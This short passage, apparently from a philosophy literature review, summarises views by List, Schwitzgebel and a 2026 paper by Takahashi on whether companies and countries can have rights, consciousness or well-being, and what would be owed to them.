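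List thinks we can hold an oil company responsible for a spill without giving it the rights of a person. In his view, the company has no experiences that could matter for their own sake, so its rights should depend on how they serve people, and perhaps animals. If Schwitzgebel's argument is right, List may be mistaken, and Schwitzgebel worries about what we would then owe to countries and companies.

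*Group well-being and the consciousness requirement* (Takahashi, 2026) defends the idea that things can go well or badly for a group against the objection that only conscious beings can have well-being. If well-being doesn't require consciousness, a policy could be bad for a company that feels nothing. We would still have to decide how much that matters compared with harm to the people who work there.
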